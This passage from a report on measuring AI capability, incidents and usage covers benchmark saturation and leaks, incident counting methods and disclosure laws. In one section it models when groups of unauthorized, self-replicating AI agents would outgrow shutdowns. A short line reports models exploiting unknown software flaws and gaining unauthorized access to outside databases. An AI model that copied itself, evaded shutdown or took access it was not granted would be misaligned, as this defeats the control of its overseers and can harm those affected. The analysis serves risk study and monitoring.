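Measuring a model's capability requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31. METR (2026) reported in February that even the expanded test was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve so many of its tasks that it barely distinguishes between them.

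Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, showed the effect. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is close to the roughly five hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.5, and the top is more than 12 times higher, so it was unclear whether progress had sped up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but that it was hard to say by how much.

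Near the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. In the original results, a few failures at trivial tasks had forced the curve to be shallow. A shallow curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to pull it down. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, which makes more sense for a model with a better record.

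Other reasonable choices also lowered the figure. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. When it also tried to correct for errors in the human timings, the horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. That seems right, since changing how the curve is fitted can't make up for a lack of tasks.

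In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it called its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not robust. These problems affect measurements of the strongest models, which are the ones that people watching for dangerous capabilities most need to know about.

In November 2026, METR published an extension, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. It concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued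 to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable AI systems, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work, and some of the people may fail the task. Open-ended tasks add another source of error because people have to judge the results.

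### Faulty and leaked tasks

Errors in a test matter more as models improve. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

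If models failed all 82 faulty problems, those problems would account for about a quarter of the 300 failures of a model that scored 40%. They would account for 82 of the 100 failures of a model that scored 80%, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, because the model might have remembered the expected answers from training. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

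In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Dropping problems can by itself change a score a lot. If a model had solved 21 of the original 50 and Epoch kept all 21, its score would rise from 42% to 49% with the same answers.

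Leaks are harder to confirm than errors. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, which could be a sign that it had trained on them. Anthropic said that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization in the tasks responsible. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks. Most of them involve making code or models perform better, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this. That strength is a reasonable explanation for the drop, but the case also shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

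*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that researchers have documented leaks in many popular ones. It recommends keeping some questions secret, replacing questions monthly, or generating new ones each time the test runs. Replacing questions makes leaks less of a problem but makes scores harder to compare over time, because a higher score on a new set of questions may not reflect a better model.

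### How climate scientists keep a record comparable

Climate scientists also have to compare readings from different instruments. Weather stations move, observers change their routines, and agencies replace old thermometers. In the 1980s the US National Weather Service began replacing glass thermometers at thousands of volunteer stations with electronic sensors in smaller shelters. Later comparisons showed that the new sensors recorded daily maximums about 0.4°C lower and minimums about 0.3°C higher than the old thermometers.

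Suppose a station's average July maximum was 30.0°C in the last year with the old thermometer and 29.9°C in the first year with the new one. The raw record shows slight cooling. But the new thermometer reads 0.4°C lower than the old one, so the corrected figure for the second July is 30.3°C, which is warmer than the first.

The best way to find such an offset is to run both instruments together for a time. In 2002, the Jason-1 satellite followed TOPEX/Poseidon along the same orbit for about seven months, roughly a minute behind, so that scientists could compare their sea surface measurements and join the two records.

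Where nobody arranged an overlap, scientists use neighbouring stations as a reference series. A hot summer affects all of them, so if one station suddenly reads half a degree higher than ten nearby stations and stays that way, the likely cause is a new instrument or location. Climate agencies record these changes in a station history and publish both the raw and adjusted data, with version numbers, so that other scientists can check the adjustments or make different ones.

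AI testers can give a new test to a 2023 model if someone has kept it, whereas climate scientists can't go back to July 1950 with a modern thermometer. But scores on the old and new editions of a test rarely differ by a constant amount. *Time Horizon 1.1* lowered GPT-4's horizon by more than half and raised GPT-5's by more than half, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into new ones. Testers therefore need to run several models of different strengths on both editions.

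### A procedure for AI tests

METR's approach already matches much of climate practice. It kept most of its tasks, reran old models, compared the two sets of software and published both sets of results. The testing institute with the 50 hacking tasks could routinely do the same.

The institute should start a new edition before the best model has solved nearly every task. Suppose that models A, B and C, in order of release, have solved 11, 27 and 46 of the 50 tasks. The institute keeps 20 of these tasks, spread across the range of difficulty, as anchors and adds 40 new ones, most of them harder, for a total of 60. It then runs A, B and C on the new edition, and runs the next model, D, on both editions.

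| Model | First edition (50 tasks) | Second edition (60 tasks) | Anchor tasks (20, in both editions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 (22%) | 6 (10%) | 4 |
| B | 27 (54%) | 18 (30%) | 11 |
| C | 46 (92%) | 33 (55%) | 18 |
| D | 49 (98%) | 45 (75%) | 19 |

Without the reruns, a chart would show the best score falling from 92% for C to 75% for D. The reruns show that D solved 45 of the new edition's tasks and C solved 33, a large improvement that was almost invisible on the first edition.

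The anchors can also help reveal leaks. Some new tasks should be as hard as the anchors, which the institute can check by confirming that models A, B and C solve both groups at about the same rate. If D then solves 19 of the 20 anchors but only half of the matching new tasks, the anchors have probably leaked. The institute should keep the anchors private and replace only a few with each edition, so that consecutive editions share most of them. School examiners use a similar method to compare results from different years' papers.

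At least one of the old models should be open-weight, so that the institute can store a copy and doesn't have to rely on a company to keep offering it. Because this model never changes, its scores can serve as the reference series. If its score rises from 40% to 46% between two quarters, and repeated runs normally vary by less than that, something in the test has changed. The institute should avoid changing the tasks and the software at the same time, or at least test each change separately, as METR did.

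The institute should publish each score with the edition, the software version and the limits on time and computing power. When it finds a mistake, it should recalculate the old scores and publish them next to the originals. Otherwise someone will eventually compare scores from before and after the correction. The institute should also state the level above which its measurements are unreliable, as METR did with its 16-hour warning, and report any higher result as "at least" that level.

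Open-ended tasks need one more check because the graders' standards can change. Graders who have read a hundred good answers may become stricter, which could make models seem to stop improving. The institute can mix some of last year's answers into this year's batch without telling the graders which are which. If those answers averaged 7 out of 10 last year and average 6 now, the graders have become stricter by about one point. A new model that averages 7 this year is therefore probably better than last year's.

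## Counting use, incidents and disclosures

To track how people use AI and what harm results, monitors rely on news stories, company reports, survey answers and filings with regulators. Few of the people who write these are trying to produce a consistent series. Monitors also can't repeat real events, such as last year's cyberattacks, to check a doubtful result the way a testing institute can rerun its 50 hacking tasks.

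### How two databases count incidents

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its purpose was to help people learn from failures, not to measure how often they happen, as the title of *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) indicates. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

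Reports outnumber incidents because several reports can describe one event. If ten newspapers cover the same robotaxi crash, editors attach all ten articles to a single incident, and later add any article about the resulting lawsuit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the current rules. Editors ask whether a specific event occurred, whether they can identify an AI system, whether AI helped cause the harm, whether the harm happened or was narrowly avoided, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge cause, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

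Under these rules, an incident has occurred if a company pays a criminal after a phone call in its director's cloned voice. If a bank clerk stops the payment, the event still counts as near harm. A researcher's demonstration that cloned voices could fool the company does not count, because nobody was harmed or nearly harmed.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI concepts, and a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common classification becomes the event's label.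 Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. For example, an attack that a company discloses in March may be counted again when the case reaches court in June.

These methods produce very different totals. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so the count could fall if a few of them lost interest.

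Mengesha and colleagues searched the larger database for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover thousands of instances. Its 12 matches for that year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful responses, nearly all from two entries.

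### Why the counts are rising

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's account of the Stanford AI Index 2026. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, with a sustained average above 300. The yearly increase of 55% could mean that AI became more harmful, but the count depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded.

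The count alone can't show how harm per use changed. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the database captured the same share of the harm, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by 20% and the share it captured grew by 30%, harm per use stayed about the same.

Incident databases record a small share of the cases in which AI causes harm, and that share can change quickly. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass. Someone must notice the harm, recognize AI's part in it, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70% of cases passed each stage, the database would contain 12% of them. If investigators became better at recognizing AI's part, so that 90% passed that stage, the share would rise to 15% and the count would rise by 29%, with no change in harm.

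Some incidents are also much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can reach the news within hours, whereas a credit-scoring system that quietly penalizes people in certain postcodes may never be reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures and acknowledges that its data overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world.

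Changes in the counting rules can also change the count. The OECD introduced its language-model method in November 2024. Its earlier method, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, used older techniques such as scoring the tone of an article's first five sentences. The OECD is right to be relabelling its older cases with the new method, but until it finishes, a difference between counts from before and after November 2024 may reflect the new method as much as any change in incidents.

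The AI Incident Database revised its guide in October 2026 to clarify that editors may record both a coordinated campaign and a single attack within it, if each is useful separately. If editors once recorded a phishing campaign against 12 banks as one incident, they might now record the campaign and two of the attacks as three incidents. An agency that needs a consistent series could have editors classify the same 200 cases under both versions to measure how much the revision changes the count.

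Autonomous driving is one field where researchers have been able to check news-based counts against a better record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

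Monthly numbers this small are bound to be erratic, and yearly totals might agree better. But self-driving cars get a lot of press coverage, so news-based counts could be even less reliable for harms that victims prefer to hide, including most cyberattacks.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of the total. This partly avoids the problem of growing coverage, because a general increase in AI news doesn't affect the shares. However, a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. If cyberattacks account for 30 of 300 reports one year and 36 of 450 the next, their share drops from 10% to 8%.

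### Turning a count into a rate

Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's website. Using a rate accounts for people flying far more now than they did then. Passenger miles measure exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur.

Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. The table shows three of their cases. The first two compare 2024 with 2025, and the third compares the year ending in October 2024 with the year ending in October 2025.

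| Case | Harm | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles in the US | 537 → 1,021 reported crashes | 57 million → 187 million miles | 9.4 → 5.4 per million miles |
| Chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in the US | 2.4 million → 4 million with a harmful response | 4 million → 12 million conversations | 60% → 33% |
| AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | No usable estimate | No usable estimate | Unknown |

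Crashes nearly doubled, but the vehicles drove more than three times as far, so the crash rate fell by about 40%. The crash figures come from mandatory reports to the federal road safety agency. The mileage is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues started with the roughly 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven by the end of 2025, and scaled it up using two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the lower share, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the higher share, about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell whichever share is right.

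A lower crash rate doesn't prove that the software improved, because companies may have added easier roads. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the crashes were. Since total crashes rose, a hospital near the test routes might have more patients even though the rate fell.

The method does not work for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues looked for data on breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. Reports from Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators and insurers, showed these breaches falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most victims was unknown, and the organizations that contributed data changed from year to year, so the fall among large firms was probably noise.

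The number of attempted attacks was even harder to find, because attackers don't report their attempts and firms rarely publicize attacks that failed. Analysts could divide by the number of large financial firms, roughly 1,500 to 2,500, but that number hardly changes from year to year. Every increase in attacks would therefore look like an increase in danger per firm, and the rate wouldn't show whether defences were working. Mengesha and colleagues declined to give a trend for this reason, which was the right decision. To measure one, a government would need to count attempted attacks on a fixed group of firms.

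### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have missed by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a new sample. If 30% of the new sample carry marks, the original catch probably contained about 30% of the population. This method is called capture-recapture, and researchers also use it on overlapping lists of patients, software faults or deaths. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning as

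*n*₁ / *N* ≈ *m* / *n*₂, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples, *m* is the number that appear in both, and *N* is the unknown total.

As a hypothetical example, database A lists 300 AI incidents from one year, database B lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The estimated total is

*N* = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000.

The databases contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 would have gone unrecorded.

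But suppose the editors of both databases read the same newspapers. Then a story that reaches one database usually reaches the other, and the overlap might be 120 instead of 60. The estimate falls to 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, even though the real number of incidents hasn't changed.

The formula requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. It also assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list, that both lists cover the same events, and that analysts match the entries correctly. These assumptions are all doubtful for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources, and the two define incidents slightly differently.

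If some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others, the estimate can be far off even if the editors never read the same article. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are sensational and 800 are quiet. Database A records 90% of the sensational ones and 10% of the quiet ones, for a total of 260. Database B records 70% and 5%, for a total of 180. If the databases record incidents independently within each group, they share 126 sensational incidents and 4 quiet ones. The estimate is then 260 × 180 / 130 = 360, or 36% of the true number. Analysts could estimate the two groups separately, but they would have to know which features make an incident likely to reach the news.

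Matching errors usually push the estimate up instead. If analysts recognize only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the original example, because the databases give different dates or names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Reporting delays have a similar effect. The autonomous-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* had a mean reporting delay of 170 days, so a December incident could be in one database by New Year and missing from the other until summer.

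With more than two lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate deaths at sea. Researchers still have to infer the number of incidents that no system recorded, using a model they cannot fully check.

Correcting for missing cases can still be valuable when two groups report at different rates. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) re-examined cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 people a year among those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 among those who were not. Correction raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, so the estimated risk for those sent rose from 1.5 to about 1.7 times that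 of the others. Comparisons of AI incidents between countries could be wrong for the same reason if one country has more reporters or more of its incidents appear in English.

Insurance claims and police files might be a better pair of lists for AI-assisted break-ins, since neither depends on the news. Even these would not be fully independent. If insurers required a police report before paying, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If companies that claimed on insurance preferred to avoid the police, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Analysts would need to know how the two systems interact before using the formula. With news-based databases, it is safer to publish the number of distinct verified incidents as a minimum.

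### Usage figures from developers and surveys

For most kinds of AI use, only the developers know how much occurs. They publish some of this information, but they choose what to count and when to release it. The table's self-harm figures, for example, depend heavily on OpenAI. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published test results on how well its models handled difficult conversations of this kind.

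Mengesha and colleagues estimated from those tests that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these percentages to all the main chatbots because other companies had not released comparable data. The apparent improvement across the industry therefore comes entirely from one company's assessment of its own models. It may be real, but the estimate would not show a rival's chatbot getting worse over the same period.

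Developers' data on misuse have a different gap. Anthropic confirmed 793 users as threat actors between March 2025 and February 2026, and Verizon's 2026 report used its records on them. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. The records give useful detail about how attackers use AI, which Verizon's breach figures lack, but they cover only the use of Anthropic's models, and only by attackers whom the company caught.

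Official surveys can cover firms that use any developer's products, but their data series also have breaks. The US Census Bureau previously asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly one firm in ten to more than one in six. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

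*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months with the same wording. Someone who joined the two series would conclude that adoption had more than doubled in a year. Survey designers can prevent this error by asking half the sample the old question and half the new one for a few rounds, and publishing both results.

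Even a consistent yes-or-no question measures only how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A firm where one employee tries a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its whole customer service department. To calculate harm rates, monitors would need data on hours of use or the number of tasks.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Companies usually keep such figures private, so publishing this one is useful.

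The index's weakness is that Anthropic defined the categories, chose the work to include and used its own models to rate it. If the rating model changed between February and August, that change could account for some of the increase. Anthropic could check by having the same model rate both months' work, and by giving outside researchers a random sample to rate without telling them the dates. If the researchers also found a rise of about 25 percentage points, the index would be much more convincing.

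The result also depends on the unit. If Claude leads 50 tasks of one hour each and employees lead 50 tasks of nine hours each, Claude's share is 50% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. An index of this kind needs a fixed unit, and readers need to know which unit it uses.

### Voluntary disclosure, legal duties and independent checks

Voluntary disclosure costs governments little and can include matters that no law covers, but companies can stop at any time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their data, computing power, models and effects. Help Net Security reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low scores for data sources, computing resources and what happens after release.

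Part of this drop may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies kept scores of 58 and three newcomers joined with 15, the average would fall to 48 without any company becoming more secretive. Comparing the same companies on the questions that both editions share would better measure the change in behaviour. The low average is harder to attribute to changes in the index, because an average of 40 means that companies missed most of the available points.

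Companies also have a legal reason not to disclose incidents. McGregor notes that developers need records of accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but sharing those records is awkward because they could help someone bring a product liability suit. He finds that cooperating on security problems is commercially simpler. A series based on voluntary reports may therefore include more attacks on AI systems than failures of the systems themselves.

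Legal duties to disclose make it riskier for companies to stay silent, but each law covers only certain companies and events. *Whose Risks Count?* used the risk disclosures that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so its sample excluded private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study also counted an incident as covered if the company had mentioned that type of risk, so the disclosure did not necessarily describe what happened.

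California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law reaches only a handful of developers, covers only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, and does not require the reports to be published. Most AI-assisted break-ins would not qualify. There will probably be so few reports each year that one more or fewer could look like a trend.

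*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, assessed the law a year after it passed. During that year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The report supports the law's approach, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies check their claims. But it says California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, decide how to sort the reports, and strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

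The first year therefore provides more evidence about how to design a reporting system than about whether AI is getting safer. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If these states define an incident differently, analysts won't be able to add their counts together. New York's law takes effect in 2027, so officials still have time to agree on common fields, such as the date of the event, the model, the harm and how the company discovered it.

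Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while reports on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine these reports or make them public, so the EU could receive hundreds without anyone adding them up.

Besides receiving reports, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, and fine companies that give false or incomplete answers. These powers would be especially useful for measuring exposure. Officials could require every large developer to state, for the same quarter and by the same definitions, how many accounts were active, how many it investigated for cyber misuse and how many it banned. A rise in bans would then be easier to interpret,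 because officials could see whether the company had more users or had investigated more of them.

Financial regulators have an advantage here because they already supervise the banks and insurers that use AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, reviewed its members' monitoring in 2025. It set out possible indicators of AI adoption and related vulnerabilities, and found data gaps that authorities needed to address. Its case study covered banks' dependence on outside AI suppliers and how concentrated those suppliers are. A bank may not know which AI developers it depends on. If it buys fraud detection from one company and a customer chatbot from another, it could report two suppliers when both products run on the same developer's model. Authorities would have to question the suppliers as well to find this out.

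Independent measurement removes the need to trust a company's totals, although it usually still requires access to the company's data. Suppose a developer has banned 80 attackers and has 10 million other active accounts. If an auditor checked a random sample of 100,000 of those accounts and found two more attackers, the best estimate would be about 200 undetected attackers. The developer would have caught 80 of 280, or 29%. An estimate based on two finds is very rough, and careful attackers might fool the auditor too. But because the sample is random, the estimate doesn't depend on what journalists noticed or what the developer chose to investigate. If the auditor repeated the audit every year with the same methods, officials could start to distinguish a fall in misuse from a fall in detection.

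## Applying population and diversity models from ecology

Counts of users, incidents and banned accounts measure how much of something there is, but not whether it will keep growing by itself or how many organizations would suffer if one widely used AI model failed. Ecologists have models for both kinds of question. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators derived from theoretical ecology, and derives three as examples from models of populations and ecosystems. An indicator derived from a model can have a definite meaning, such as the size at which a population starts to grow, but only if the model fits what it describes.

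### When a population of AI agents would grow

A population grows when additions exceed losses. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) applied this rule to groups of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that run without authorization and try to add to their number. Nobody has observed sustained growth in such a group, and they wanted to work out in advance what would determine whether one died out or kept growing.

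They call each member of the group a unit. Suppose each of *N* units makes its own attempt to add others and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ units on average. Over the same period a fraction μ of the existing units disappears, for instance because operators shut them down. The expected change in one round of attempts is

κ*qN* − μ*N* = *N*(κ*q* − μ).

The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ, the losses divided by the additions. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, for example, the critical probability is 0.2. A population whose units succeed only 10% of the time then shrinks by 5% a round, whether it has 16 units or 10,000, because doubling the population doubles both the additions and the losses.

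Population size matters if the units work together. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. When animals depend on each other strongly enough, a population grows if it is above some critical size and declines if it is below it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

In the collaborative version of the model, all *N* units make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds κ units for every existing unit, so the population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than the same critical probability, *c* = μ/κ.

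To find out how *p* depends on *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching choices. They assume that searching a little deeper always removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If a test group fails with probability 1 − *p*₀ when it searches to depth *d*₀, the probability of failure at depth *d* is

(1 − *p*₀) × exp(−ρ(*d* − *d*₀)),

where ρ measures how much extra depth helps. Each extra level also multiplies the work by the number of branches, *B*, so depth rises only with the logarithm of the work. If the units divide the search without duplicating each other, the work they can do is proportional to *N*. Substituting this into the formula gives

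*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β), with β = ρ / ln *B*.

*N*₀ is the size of the test group, and β, the collaboration gain, sets how fast failures decline as the group grows. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *c* and solving for *N* gives the critical population:

*N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *c*))^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. The critical probability is 20% and the gain is 0.035. The critical population is therefore

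16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 16 × 28.9 ≈ 463.

The tested group would decline, but a group of more than 463 of the same units would be expected to grow. Each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, so the group has to double almost five times to raise its success rate from 10% to 20%.

The threshold applies to the average outcome, and luck can easily take a group across it. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, a group of 500 loses 50 units a round and has about a one-in-five chance of gaining 250. Without that gain, it falls to 450 after the first round, which is below the threshold. A group of 400 has a similar chance of jumping to 560, so a developer that kept its groups just under 463 would still be taking a considerable risk.

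The result also depends on how well agents share work. Crawley and Tanaka cite evidence that coordination can limit or cancel the benefit of adding agents, so they tried other assumptions, keeping *p*₀, *c* and β the same.

| How useful work changes as the group grows | Groups expected to grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to size | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly than size (as *N* to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
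| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Above about 550 |
| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |

With a bottleneck, no group would grow if the gain were 0.0259 or less. With congestion, the cutoff is 0.0332, just below the gain in the example.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that resources don't run out and that units in a large group are no more likely to be shut down than those in a small one. The second assumption is doubtful, since a thousand unauthorized systems leave more traces than ten. If losses increased from 10% to 12.5% a round, the critical population in the example would rise from 463 to about 2,900, so finding and shutting down units slightly faster could make a big difference.

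The example's numbers, including the 10% success rate, are illustrative, and nobody has measured κ or μ for unauthorized agents. The closest data concern the collaboration gain. OpenAI published the success rates of its GPT-5.6 Sol model with 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to each set of results. The gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

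Each fit uses only three points, OpenAI gave no standard errors, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can increase their own number. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data don't contradict their model, and the data can't support more than that. If the gain could be anywhere in the SEC-Bench Pro range, the critical population in their example could be from about 90 to 1,800.

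Narrowing that range would take a lot of testing. Suppose the laboratory knows that 16 units succeed exactly 10% of the time, and it now tests groups of 64. These groups should succeed 14.3% of the time if the gain is 0.035 and 13.1% if it is 0.025. The critical population is 463 in the first case and nearly 1,800 in the second. Even with 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, almost as large as the 1.2-point difference between the two success rates.

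Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers gradually increase the size of agent groups in controlled environments and measure how success changes with size. They want developers to repeat this for every new generation of models, because more capable units lower the threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent results on cyber tasks stop at 16. The argument for testing larger groups requires only that larger groups succeed more often and that the increase could be enough for additions to overtake losses, so it doesn't depend on the figure of 463.

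### How many models people depend on

Ecologists also measure how evenly individuals are spread across species. A pond with three species of fish is not very diverse if 98% of the fish belong to one of them. If *s*ᵢ is the share of species *i*, the effective number of species is

1 / Σ*s*ᵢ².

The sum is the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. The effective number is how many equally common species would give the same chance. Economists use the same sum, which they call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

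Suppose a country's hospitals use three AI models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squares of the shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number of models is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the sum would be 0.66 and the effective number about 1.5. Hospitals use three models in both cases, but in the second a fault in the leading model would affect four hospitals in five.

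The effective number depends on what the shares measure. A model with 10% of all users might handle most emergency calls, so an agency worried about emergencies should use shares of those calls. The analyst also has to check which model each supplier uses, as with the bank whose two suppliers both ran on one developer's model. If five suppliers have 20% each, the effective number is 5. If three of them use the same model, the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, and the effective number falls to 2.3.

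This formula treats any two models as completely different. Ecologists have another version that allows for similarity between species:

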